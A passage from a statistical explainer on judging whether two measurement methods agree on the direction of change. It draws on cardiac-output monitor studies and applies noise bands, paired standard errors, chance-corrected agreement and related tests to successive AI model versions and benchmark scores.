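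The benchmark is still in use. *Noninvasive cardiac index estimation under general anaesthesia*, a recent test of a monitor called VenArt, reports 95.9% agreement with ultrasound using a 15% band. That band is 0.40 litres per minute per square metre, which is 15% of the average reading of 2.65. Other researchers measure each change as a percentage of the patient's previous reading, so "15%" can mean different things in different studies.

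The pass mark varies too. Critchley (2011) gave it as 90 to 95% in *Pulse contour analysis*, a commentary on three monitors that had scored 74%, 72% and 59%. *Performance of a capnodynamic method estimating effective pulmonary blood flow* uses 92% with a 10% band. A narrower band makes the test harder to pass. In *Noninvasive tracking of mixed venous oxygen saturation via near-infrared spectroscopy cerebral oximetry*, one brain-oxygen sensor agreed with the reference 81.5% of the time with a 5% band and 93.1% with a 10% band, so whether it passed depended on the band. Hiraishi and colleagues (2021) observed that the field had no commonly accepted criterion.

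There is little reason to apply the 15% figure to AI. If models score about 80 points on a benchmark, 15% of the average is 12 points, and a band that wide would exclude most ordinary updates. The small number of versions is also a problem. With 12 or fewer counted changes, a single disagreement puts the result below 92%, so passing requires agreement on every counted change.

A confidence interval would show this uncertainty. Rieger and colleagues calculate one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling at random from the observed changes, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the agreement for each sample. In one of their simulations, where the true agreement was about 75%, the 90% interval was about 26 percentage points wide with 30 changes and 11 points wide with 168. Few AI developers have even 30 public releases to compare. These intervals also assume that the changes are unrelated,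 which is doubtful for successive versions of one model.

### Several changes from the same patient

The ordinary formula pools all patients' changes as if each came from a different person. Hiraishi and colleagues proposed an alternative that accounts for how one patient's changes are related. If each patient has two successive changes, both measured by both methods, the analyst assumes that the four resulting numbers follow a multivariate normal distribution and estimates its means, variances and covariances from all the patients. The analyst then uses the fitted distribution to calculate the probability that the methods agree on both changes, given that neither change falls inside the band. A looser version requires agreement on at least one of the two changes.

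Small changes still help to estimate the distribution, even though the final probability leaves them out. The ordinary formula throws them away.

Hiraishi and colleagues tested their measure on simulated groups of 15 or 40 patients. In some groups, the two methods' average changes truly had the same signs, and a good measure should give these groups higher values than the others. For a randomly chosen pair with one group of each kind, the chance of this was 96.7% with their measure and 93.8% with the ordinary formula. They also used real blood pressure readings, taken three times from each of 85 people by two human observers and a machine. They treated the two observers as agreeing with each other and the machine as disagreeing with both, and the figures were 99.9% and 96.4%. Their measure did modestly better in both tests, and the ordinary formula also did fairly well.

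The new measure is stricter when it requires agreement on every change. If two methods agree on 90% of changes and the changes are unrelated, they agree on both of a patient's changes only 81% of the time. The 92% benchmark therefore does not apply to the new measure.

For AI models, the equivalent of a patient would be one company's series of versions. Two changes per series require estimating 4 means and 10 variances and covariances. Five changes require 10 means and 55 variances and covariances, and there are too few companies to estimate that many.

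### A 1000% rise and a 1% rise

In *Evaluation of cardiac output by 5 arterial pulse contour techniques*, Fischer, Diouf and colleagues (2016) object that directional agreement ignores the size of the changes. The methods count as agreeing even if the reference shows a rise of 1000% and the test method a rise of 1%. A doctor who relied on the test method would see almost no change in a patient whose condition had changed dramatically.

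A cross-shaped band would remove this example because 1% is a small change, but it would keep a 1000% rise paired with a 20% rise. The objection therefore still applies for anyone who needs the size of a change as well as its sign.

Critchley and colleagues proposed the polar plot, which rotates a four-quadrant plot by 45 degrees so that the diagonal line of equal changes becomes horizontal. Each point's angle from this line shows how far the two methods disagree, and its distance from the centre shows how large the change was. For example, a rise of 1000% by one method paired with a rise of 1% by the other has an angle of almost 45 degrees. Falls lie on the opposite side of the centre from rises, and the analyst measures their angles from the same line.

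A monitor passes if the average angle is within 5 degrees of zero and about 95% of the angles are within 30 degrees. VenArt met both conditions, with an average of 0.75 degrees and limits of −26.0 and 27.5 degrees. Some researchers instead report the share of points within 30 degrees, and the capnodynamic study requires more than 90%.

Thirty degrees is generous, because at that angle one method's change is 3.7 times the other's. An average angle of 5 degrees corresponds to changes that differ by about 19%.

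In the panel and grader example, updates 1, 3 and 6 have angles between 11 and 15 degrees and pass. Both scores rose in update 7, but the grader's rose ten times as much as the panel's, so the update has an angle of 39 degrees and fails. If the same six updates remain after the noise band is applied, agreement falls from 67% to 50%.

The angles make sense only when both methods use the same scale. A panel and a grader that both score answers from 0 to 100 might meet this condition. Two different benchmarks usually don't, since a gain of 5 points may be easy on one and very hard on the other. The analyst could rescale the scores first, but then the angles would depend on the rescaling. The four-quadrant plot avoids this problem because stretching one axis never moves a point into another quadrant.

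### How a polar plot can lose the worst disagreements

The polar plot also has a noise band around its centre. Whether a point falls inside the band depends on how the analyst calculates the point's distance from the centre, and one method causes serious problems.

The panel and the grader clearly contradict each other only on Update 8, where their changes are −5 and +3. The average is −1, so if the analyst uses its absolute value as the distance, the update lies 1 point from the centre and a 2-point band excludes it. Changes of −50 and +50 would average zero, so any band would exclude them. On the four-quadrant plot, such a band is a diagonal strip along the line where the changes are equal and opposite. Fischer and colleagues list this exclusion among the faults of the polar plot, since it removes the most discordant changes. In *Tracking Changes in Cardiac Output*, Saugel, Grothe and Wagner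 also warn that the polar plot can exclude important measurements. They add that its nonlinear transformation may make the data harder to see clearly.

Removing the minus signs before averaging solves this problem. The distance for update 8 is then (5 + 3)/2 = 4, and the point stays in the analysis. Martini, Annunziata and colleagues (2026) calculate it this way in *Trending ability of electrical cardiometry for non-invasive cardiac output monitoring*. *The value of arterial pressure waveform cardiac output measurements* describes the distance only as the average of the two methods' values, without specifying whether the minus signs were removed first.

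Martini and colleagues compared electrodes on the skin with ultrasound in premature babies. They removed pairs whose average change was less than 20% of the overall average. Of the remaining changes, 40 of 46 (87%) from the first to the second day of life were within 30 degrees, as were 36 of 41 (88%) from the second to the third. Both shares are below the 90% threshold used in the capnodynamic study, though Martini and colleagues call the performance good. The average angle for the later period was −7.2 degrees, which is outside the 5-degree limit, but its margin of error includes zero.

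Researchers still disagree about which plot to use. Odor and colleagues recommend polar plots for showing trends. Rieger, Saugel, Grothe and colleagues prefer the four-quadrant plot. They argue that it shows the size and direction of each change, and that the polar plot is less clear and adds no information about direction.

### The trend interchangeability method

Fischer and colleagues objected that the 30-degree limit was subjective and came from a single study of 24 heart-surgery patients, although Critchley's group had also checked it against 15 other studies. They proposed the trend interchangeability method, a two-step test based on the known precision of the reference method.

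The analyst first decides whether the reference method shows a real change. Suppose its readings are repeatable to within 5%. A reading of 5.0 litres per minute then represents a range of 4.75 to 5.25. If the next reading is 5.4, its range starts at 5.13 and overlaps with the first, so the change is uninterpretable and the analyst excludes it. If the next reading is 6.0, its range starts at 5.7, and the change counts. The rule excludes a strip of small changes on the reference method, and the strip widens as the readings increase.

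The second step is to check whether the test method changed by about the same amount as the reference. Suppose the test method first read 5.5, half a litre above the reference. If it tracks the reference perfectly, it should read 6.5 when the reference reaches 6.0. Allowing for the 5% margin of error gives a range of roughly 6.2 to 6.8. A reading of 6.6 is inside the range, so the change is interchangeable with the reference's change. A reading of 6.0 is outside, but its own margin of error overlaps with the range, so the change falls in a grey zone. A reading of 5.6 is too far away, so the change is not interchangeable, even though the test method rose. The final result is the number of interchangeable changes divided by the number of interpretable ones.

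Fischer and colleagues applied this to five monitors, using the same 24 patients whose data had helped set the 30-degree limit. Of 172 changes, 88 were uninterpretable. Of the other 84, 18 to 30 (21% to 36%) were interchangeable, depending on the monitor. They rate anything below 75% as not clinically relevant, though they concede that their rating scale is subjective too.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed precision of the reference. In a simulation with 300 changes, 22% of interpretable changes were interchangeable when the reference was assumed to be repeatable to within 5%, and 67% when the same readings were analyzed assuming repeatability only to within 20%. Assuming a less precise reference widens the range of acceptable readings, which makes the test method look better. Anyone using this analysis therefore needs a good independent estimate of how repeatable the reference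 is.

A monitor can have low interchangeability and still get the direction of change right. One that always showed exactly half the true change would have perfect directional agreement but would fail the interchangeability test on most large changes.

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of hemodynamic measurement methods during orthotopic liver transplantation*, show how far the three measures can diverge. They compared a monitor called PiCCO with a catheter in the pulmonary artery in 52 patients, at eight points during surgery, which gave 364 changes in cardiac output:

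| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Directional agreement, 10% band | 73% |
| Share within 30 degrees on the polar plot, 10% band | 48% |
| Share of interpretable changes that were interchangeable | 20% (37 of 190) |

Feng and colleagues required at least 90% on each measure, so the monitor failed them all. It still matched the catheter's direction nearly three times out of four, though a doctor who saw only the 20% might conclude that it usually got the direction wrong.

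## How wide should the noise band be?

The noise band has to cover the changes that a method would show even if the model had stayed the same. The 2-point band in the panel and grader example was arbitrary because the scores were made up. With real scores, the analyst has to find out how much each method's results vary by chance.

### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark's questions are only a sample of the questions it could have contained. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model's answers never change between runs, the second is not reliably better, because a different set of 100 questions would typically shift a score by about 5 points. Rerunning the benchmark does not reveal this noise, since the questions stay the same.

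Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a version can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this randomness, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing so just to get a steadier score. At the lowest temperature, a model that used to get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time gets it right every time, and one that got it right 40% of the time never does. The score then depends more on which questions the benchmark includes. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang measured about the same total noise at a low temperature as at a high one.

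Language-model graders add noise of their own. A grader may mark the same answer differently the second time, and its marks also depend on which model does the grading and how the developer words the instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for such choices, so the real error was about two to three times the reported one. Grading more answers does not fix this, because the same grader and instructions affect every answer.

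*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that constant differences in how generously graders score made up over 94% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. These differences cancel out of the change in score between two versions if the same grader scores both.

Training is partly random too. A model starts from random weights and sees its training data in a random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a small model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints of training.

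Whether variation between training runs counts as noise depends on what the comparison is for. A developer testing a new training recipe has reason to care whether a model is better because of a lucky run, since the luck will not repeat, but a company choosing between two released models does not.

### The standard error of a change

Suppose a benchmark has n questions. For each question, let x₁ be the average score that the old version would get over many attempts, and let v₁ be the variance of single attempts around that average, averaged over all questions. Let x₂ and v₂ be the same quantities for the new version. The standard error of the old version's score is then

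SE₁ = √[(Var(x₁) + v₁)/n].

The first term is the noise from the choice of questions, and the second is the noise from randomly sampling answers. If each answer is either right or wrong and the version gets a share p of them right, the formula reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the two versions answer different questions, their errors are independent and the variances add up:

SE of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

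If they answer the same questions, the analyst can subtract the scores question by question. Miller shows that the standard error then becomes

SE of the change = √{[Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) − 2Cov(x₁, x₂) + v₁ + v₂]/n}.

The covariance is positive when the same questions are hard for both versions, as they nearly always are, so pairing reduces the standard error. Pairing does not reduce v₁ or v₂, so the developer has each version answer every question several times and averages the results, which divides v₁ and v₂ by the number of attempts.

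In practice, the analyst takes the difference on each question, finds the standard deviation of those differences and divides it by √n, with no need to estimate each term. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this is the two-model case of repeated-measures analysis of variance, a standard method that can handle a series of versions at once.

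Suppose an old version gets 300 of 500 questions right (60%) and a new version gets 315 right (63%):

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 255 | 45 |
| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 140 |

Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points for each score and 3.1 points for the change. If the scores are paired by question, only the 105 questions on which the versions differ contribute, and the standard error of the change is 2.0 points. A band of 1.96 standard errors on either side of zero contains 95% of changes that are pure noise. That is 6 points on either side without pairing and 4 points with it, so the 3-point gain is inside both bands.

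Now suppose each version answers every question ten times. Wang found that on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the question noise in a paired comparison is typically less than half the noise from sampling answers. If it is exactly half here, ten answers per question reduce the standard error to 1.1 points and the band to 2.1. If the gain is still 3 points, it now counts because it exceeds the band.

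The improvement can be even larger when the versions are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With pairing and one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. Without pairing, Wang could not tell which run was better.

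If only the published scores are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error of a change is about the same as the standard error of one score. In the example, this gives 2.2 points instead of 2.0. The rule comes from benchmarks with right and wrong answers and may not hold for other kinds.

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points for one model when treating the 2,500 questions as independent, and 1.62 when grouping them by problem. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, grouping tripled the standard error.

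A band of 1.96 standard errors also leaves out many real changes. If the true gain is equal to the width of the band, the measured gain falls inside it half the time. A true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time, which is 5.7 points in the 500-question example with one attempt per question. A narrower band would keep more real changes, but the measured direction of some would be unreliable. If two methods have unrelated errors and the true change is one standard error on each, they agree on its direction only 73% of the time, compared with 96% when the change is two standard errors.

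### Checkpoint noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

The formulas above leave out the randomness of training. Training the same model many times would measure it, but that is far too expensive for large models, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper way. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different random starting weights and ten with different data orders, and tested them on a range of benchmarks. Benchmarks on which the finished models' scores differed a lot were also the ones on which a single model's score varied a lot between its last checkpoints. These changes between checkpoints explained 82% of the variation between benchmarks in noise from starting weights, and 86% in noise from data order.

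They therefore define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. This requires no extra training. Five checkpoints give a rough estimate, and 20 are enough to get within 20% of the true value for most benchmarks.

Noise alone does not make a benchmark useless, because the differences between models may be much larger. Heineman and colleagues define the signal as the gap between the best and the worst of a group of similar-sized models, also divided by their average score. The signal-to-noise ratio is

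(highest score − lowest score)/average score, divided by the noise.

They tested whether this ratio is useful on DataDecide, an existing collection of small and large models trained on 25 different datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one. They call the share of pairs where this was true "decision accuracy". It is directional agreement with the small models as the test method, the large models as the reference, and no noise band. The large models had only about 1 billion parameters.

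The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy well across benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.79, and explained roughly 60% of the variation. Neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. For example, MMLU (exam questions) and CommonsenseQA had almost the same signal, but CommonsenseQA had more than twice the noise. Its decision accuracy also varied more when the researchers picked at random among the last five checkpoints.

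Three ways of raising the ratio also raised decision accuracy. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised it by 2.6 percentage points. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. The largest gains came from replacing right-or-wrong scoring with a measure of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, small models trained on different data nearly all fail, and decision accuracy was 51% with right-or-wrong scoring, about chance, and 90% with the probability measure.

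Adding questions did not reliably reduce noise. A benchmark of about 30,000 questions written by a language model had more checkpoint noise than 300 questions from ARC Easy, an older science test.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the same institute, describes how the developers used this method to choose benchmarks. They measured noise over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model, OLMo 2 13B, and signal across ten models from other developers. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to alternate between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. In the data of Heineman and colleagues, BoolQ had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio of any single benchmark for models of that size, 1.18, so the gap between the best and worst models was barely larger than one standard deviation of the noise. The *Olmo 3* developers kept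 CRUXEval, which tests a skill they cared about, but left it out of the code average because its noise would have swamped the other scores. They also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with the full sets.

Wang objects that checkpoint wobble misses the noise from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. One training curve can stay above another from start to finish and still fall below it on a new set of questions. On BoolQ, however, Heineman and colleagues find that the usual statistical error is small and the wobble is large. Both points are right, so a developer comparing training recipes should allow for both sources of noise. Checkpoint wobble already includes the noise from randomly sampling answers, so the variance of a change is roughly the variance from the choice of questions plus twice the variance of the wobble.

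### Why each method needs its own band

Noise varies greatly between benchmarks. The table uses the noise that Heineman and colleagues measured for a model with 7 billion parameters. The last column shows the resulting band for a score of 60 points, calculated as 1.96 × √2 × noise × 60. The √2 accounts for the noise in both of the scores being compared.

| Benchmark | Noise, as a share of the score | Band at a score of 60 |
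|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (finishing everyday descriptions) | 0.3% | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 1.4% | 2.3 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.3% | 8.8 points |
| MBPP (short programs) | 7.5% | 12.5 points |

If a developer compared HellaSwag with GSM8K using a 3-point noise band for both, they would dismiss many real changes on HellaSwag as noise and count a lot of noise on GSM8K as real change. The two benchmarks would then seem to disagree about direction much more than they do.

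The noise also depends on the model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, GSM8K's noise was 2.4%, less than half as much. A version that gets 95% of 500 questions right has a standard error of 1.0 point, compared with 2.2 points for one that gets half right. A band chosen for last year's models may therefore be too wide for newer ones.

A simple solution is to divide each change by its own standard error and leave out updates for which both methods' results are between −1.96 and 1.96. The cut-off is then the same for both methods, but the band's width in points varies with the method and the update. Even if the model never changes, about 10% of its updates will fall outside this square band, because either method's result can fall outside that range by chance.

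### What a method can detect and what matters

The calculations so far give the smallest change that a method can detect, but a detectable change may be too small to matter. If the 500-question benchmark had 50,000 questions, the standard error would fall from 2.0 points to 0.2, and a gain of half a point would be well outside the noise, though few users would notice it. A developer might reasonably still choose a band of 2 points, because smaller changes would not affect any decision. For the rate of a rare behaviour, the developer might set the band as a ratio, such as a 1.5-fold change.

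A benchmark that cannot detect important changes is a worse problem. Suppose a loss of 1 point on a safety benchmark would be enough to delay a release, but the benchmark cannot detect changes below 4 points. The noise band should then be 4 points, but the resulting agreement does not show whether the methods agree on losses between 1 and 4 points, which are also large enough to delay the release. Finding that out requires a more precise benchmark.

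Medicine uses a noise band called the least significant change, which is the smallest change a device can detect. Doctors usually calculate it from repeated readings of a stable patient. If single readings have a standard deviation of s, the least significant change is 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8s.

Yu, Grude and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic monitoring of single-wall MAPSE by transesophageal echocardiography*, set their band this way. They tested a program that uses ultrasound to measure how far the ring around the mitral valve moves with each heartbeat, which shows how well the heart is pumping. They compared the program's measurements at one wall of the heart with the average of doctors' manual measurements at up to four walls. An earlier study had put the program's least significant change at 1.8 mm, which implies a scatter of about 0.65 mm between single readings if the researchers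 used the usual formula. Of 155 changes, 138 fell outside the band, and the two methods agreed on the direction of 126 of those (91%).

The 1.8 mm came from the program alone, but Yu and colleagues also used it for the reference. Their band was also square, so it kept a small change measured by the program if the doctors measured a large one. At the septal wall, between the heart's two lower chambers, the program's average change was 1.8 mm, no larger than the band, but the band excluded only 6 of 39 changes. Agreement there was 88%, the lowest of the four walls. Some of the disagreements may have been changes too small for the program to measure.

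### Reliable change on single questions

The same idea works for a single question if the model answers it several times. The rule that Cacioli borrowed from clinical psychology, called the reliable change index, works this way. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of correct answers that the old and new versions gave to a question. The index is

RCI = (p₂ − p₁)/S, where S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²) and SEM = SD × √(1 − r).

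SD is the standard deviation of p across all questions for one version. The reliability, r, is close to 1 when a version's repeated answers to the same question are consistent. Cacioli estimated r by repeatedly splitting each question's ten answers into two random groups of five and checking how well the groups matched. A question counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

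The results for 2,000 questions were:

| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average score | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Questions that reliably rose | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably fell | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

Most of the unchanged questions were ones the models always got right or always got wrong. Cacioli excludes questions where both versions scored 0% or both scored 100%, and reports that 47% of the rest rose and 39% fell for Qwen, while 34% rose and 28% fell for Llama. (The Llama figures are inconsistent, since these percentages imply 591 changed questions but the table implies only 426.) Large movements in both directions mostly cancelled, leaving a small gain in the average.

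Scoring each question only once misses real changes as well as showing false ones. Of 425 questions that reliably changed between the Llama versions, 179 (42%) showed no change when each version answered once, at the lowest temperature. For example, if the older version answers a question correctly 6 times in ten and the newer one 9 times in ten, both may well get it right on a single attempt.

The band in this study is too narrow for some questions. The index passes 1.96 at a change of 0.167 for Llama and 0.107 for Qwen, so two more correct answers out of ten count as a reliable change for either model. But if a version gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2.2 answers. The formula uses one value of S for every question, and that value is small because the models always got many questions right or always got them wrong.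 Cacioli found even more reliable changes when calculating the error separately by difficulty, and considers the single value cautious, but it hardly seems cautious for questions near 50%. The Qwen result depends little on the narrow band, because half of its reliable changes involved at least nine answers in ten.

### Requiring both significance and a large change

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) set a noise band based on both what they could detect and how large a change matters. They studied what happens when a company has to move software that relies on an OpenAI model to a newer one. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered 900 questions 50 times. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably changed only if the difference was statistically significant, after correcting for testing many questions at once, and the share of correct answers shifted by at least 20 percentage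 points.

To check these rules, they shuffled the answers between the two versions at random and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Any change that appeared after shuffling would have been false, and there were none. In the real data, 12% to 24% of questions changed reliably, depending on the benchmark and the update. Every update brought both rises and falls on every benchmark, as the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol shows:

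| Benchmark | Change in average score | Reliably rose | Reliably fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (500 knowledge questions) | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Omni-MATH hard (100 mathematics problems) | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| IFBench (300 tests of following instructions) | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Fifty attempts per question remove most of the noise from sampling answers, but none of the noise from the choice of questions. Scores rose on 9 of the mathematics problems and fell on 15. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time. The new model was very probably worse on these 100 problems, but it might not be worse on another 100 like them.

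The IFBench result also depends on whether the benchmark's strict scoring rule is used or its looser one, which forgives small formatting errors. The score fell by 3.9 points under the strict rule and by 0.04 under the loose one. Both changes are negative, so a count without a noise band would record agreement, even though the score barely changed under the loose rule. A square band would also count this as agreement, because the change under the strict rule is large.

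Xu and Wu repeated their analysis with thresholds of 10, 15 and 25 percentage points instead of 20. Lowering the threshold to 10 added at most 2 percentage points to the share of changed questions, because the significance test had already removed nearly all the smaller shifts. Raising it to 25 reduced the share by up to 6 points. Rises and falls still appeared in every case, so the main finding does not depend on the choice of 20.

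### When the width changes the verdict

Some results depend more on the width of the band. In *Noninvasive tracking of mixed venous oxygen saturation via near-infrared spectroscopy cerebral oximetry*, the brain-oxygen sensor that passed the 92% benchmark only with the wider band was not the only one whose agreement rose with it. On the left side of the forehead, one make of sensor agreed with the reference catheter on 80.5% of changes with a 5% band and 90.6% with a 10% band, and a second make rose from 79.2% to 91.9%.

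The researchers took the 10% band from earlier research and based the 5% band on the catheter's precision, which is about 4 percentage points on an average reading of 80. That precision applies to a single reading. A change contains the errors of two readings, so by the same reasoning the band should have been about 7%. The calculation also leaves out the forehead sensors, which may well be less precise than the catheter.

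In the patients with the first sensor, the catheter's reading changed by at least 5% in 14.7% of the five-minute intervals and by at least 10% in only 4.2%. The 90.6% figure therefore applies to rare, large swings in oxygen. The study does not report how many changes each band removed.

With few versions, the effect of the width can be extreme. Applying square bands of different widths to the eight updates of the panel and grader example gives:

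| Band | Updates dropped | Updates counted | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 63% |
| 2 points | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 5 points | 5 | 3 | 67% |
| 6 points | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| 7 points | 7 | 1 | 0% |

An analyst who chose the width after seeing this table could report anything from 0% to 67%. The analyst should therefore fix the band before comparing the methods, just as Yu and colleagues settled their statistical plan before they saw the results. Repeated tests of a single version can provide the data for setting the band. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, taken from an earlier method by Kaplan. It compares two samples of answers from the same model, so any change between them must be noise. This test covers noise from the sampling of answers and the grader's inconsistency, but the analyst still has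 to add the noise from the choice of questions and, when comparing training recipes, from training.

Even a band fixed in advance depends on an estimate of the noise, so it helps to report agreement at half and double the chosen width as well. Each figure should come with the number of updates it is based on. In the table above, agreement is 67% with both the 2-point and 5-point bands, but the first figure is based on six updates and the second on three.

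## How much agreement would appear even if the methods were unrelated?

Two unrelated methods can agree on the direction of more than 90% of changes if both scores nearly always rise. Suppose each method's score rises on a share p of updates and the methods have nothing else in common. Both rise on p² of updates and both fall on (1 − p)², so the agreement to expect by chance is

p² + (1 − p)².

| Share of updates on which each method rises | Agreement between unrelated methods |
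|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 96% | 92% |

Developers release a new version because they think it is better than the old one, so most benchmark scores rise on most updates. This shared trend can make unrelated benchmarks agree. A benchmark of chess puzzles and a benchmark of Finnish translation measure nothing in common, but if each rose on 96% of updates, they could still reach the 92% agreement that anaesthetists expect of a heart monitor.

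If one method's score rises on a share p of updates and the other's rises on a share q, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

### Business cycles

Economists ran into the same problem when they asked whether two countries' economies grow and shrink together. Harding and Pagan (1999), in *Dissecting the Cycle*, divided each economy's history into expansions and contractions and calculated the share of time that two economies spent in the same phase. They then worked out what this share would have been if the economies were unrelated. The last column below takes the excess over chance and divides it by the largest excess possible:

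| Compared with US output | Same phase | Expected by chance | Excess, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK output | 82% | 72% | 0.36 |
| Australian output | 86% | 76% | 0.42 |
| US consumption | 89% | 81% | 0.42 |
| US investment | 78% | 61% | 0.44 |

Investment has the lowest raw agreement of the four, but only because it spends more time falling than the others. After correction for chance, it follows US output about as closely as consumption does.

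Harding and Pagan also show that if each period's growth is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the chance of a fall depends only on the average growth divided by its standard deviation. A benchmark score whose gains average 2 points with a standard deviation of 3 would fall on about 25% of updates. If the gains averaged 4 points with the same standard deviation, it would fall on about 9%.

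Pagan (2005), in *Some Econometric Analysis of Constructed Binary Time Series*, concedes that a policymaker may care only about how often two economies are in the same phase, not why. An AI developer usually has to care why. If a grader has matched the expert panel only because both sets of scores kept rising, the match gives no reason to expect the grader's scores to fall when a version gets worse.

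### Cohen's kappa on a table of signs

The last column of the table above is Cohen's kappa, (P − C)/(1 − C), with "up" and "down" as the two verdicts. P is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two methods have scored 20 updates, after removing those inside the noise band:

| | Method B up | Method B down |
|---|---|---|
| **Method A up** | 15 | 2 |
| **Method A down** | 1 | 2 |

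The two methods agree on the direction of change in 17 of 20 updates, or 85%. Method A's score rose in 85% of the updates and method B's in 80%, so if the methods were unrelated, we would still expect them to agree in 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71% of updates. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected level as a fraction of the maximum possible, is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48.

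Kappa takes each method's share of rises as given and asks how much better the signs match than they would if each method's rises and falls came in an unrelated order. This breaks down when almost every change is a rise. Suppose that over 50 updates each method falls exactly twice:

| Falls in common | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | −0.04 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |

Kappa can take almost any value depending on whether two falls coincide, and the other 46 or more updates hardly affect it. If only one method ever falls, kappa is exactly zero, no matter how rare the falls are. If neither method falls, C is 100% and the formula for kappa becomes zero divided by zero.

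Medical researchers call this the kappa paradox. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* describes doctors' long-standing unhappiness with a statistic that can be low when agreement is high. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe the advantages of an alternative, Gwet's AC1. AC1 sets chance agreement at 2m(1 − m), where m is the share of changes that are rises, averaged over the two methods. In the first row of the table, chance agreement by this formula is only 8%, and AC1 is 0.91.

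AC1 is a poor choice for measuring agreement on the direction of change because its estimate of chance agreement is too low. Two unrelated methods that each rise on 96% of updates agree 92% of the time, and AC1 counts nearly all of that as real agreement. Its low estimate makes sense for two doctors if they agree by chance only when they are guessing. Kappa's instability fairly reflects the data, since two falls per method are too few to show whether the methods fall together.

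### A test from economic forecasting

Kappa gives the size of the excess over chance but not whether luck could explain it. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, devised a test for this, meant for economists who want to know whether a forecaster can predict the direction of a change. Their statistic divides the same excess, P − C, by its standard error. With n changes, of which one method rises on a share p and the other on a share q, it simplifies to

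PT = (P − C) / √[4p(1 − p)q(1 − q)(n − 1)/n²].

If the methods are unrelated and n is large, PT follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 would occur 5% of the time. For the 20 updates above, PT is 0.14/0.062 = 2.25, and a value at least that high would occur about 1% of the time. The Python library statsmodels leaves out a small term in the variance and would give 2.19. The statsmodels value is exactly the correlation between the two columns of signs (coded 1 for up and 0 for down) multiplied by √n.

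The 1% is too low because the sample is small, with only 20 updates, three falls by one method and four by the other. If the falls were scattered at random, the two methods would share at least two of them about 9% of the time. An analyst with so few falls should calculate this probability directly, or shuffle one method's signs a few thousand times and count how often at least two falls coincide.

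The test also works on a table with more categories, such as up, flat and down, where it compares the number of matching cases with the number expected by chance. But with three categories, two methods can be related in a way that leaves the number of matches at the chance level, and the test would miss this. It is also undefined if either method never shows a fall, whereas kappa is undefined only if neither method ever shows one.

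### When rises and falls come in runs

The Pesaran-Timmermann test is valid only if each change is independent of the one before. Economic data tend to violate this because growth comes in long runs. If two unrelated series both have long runs, one chance overlap produces many matches in a row, and the test counts each match as separate evidence.

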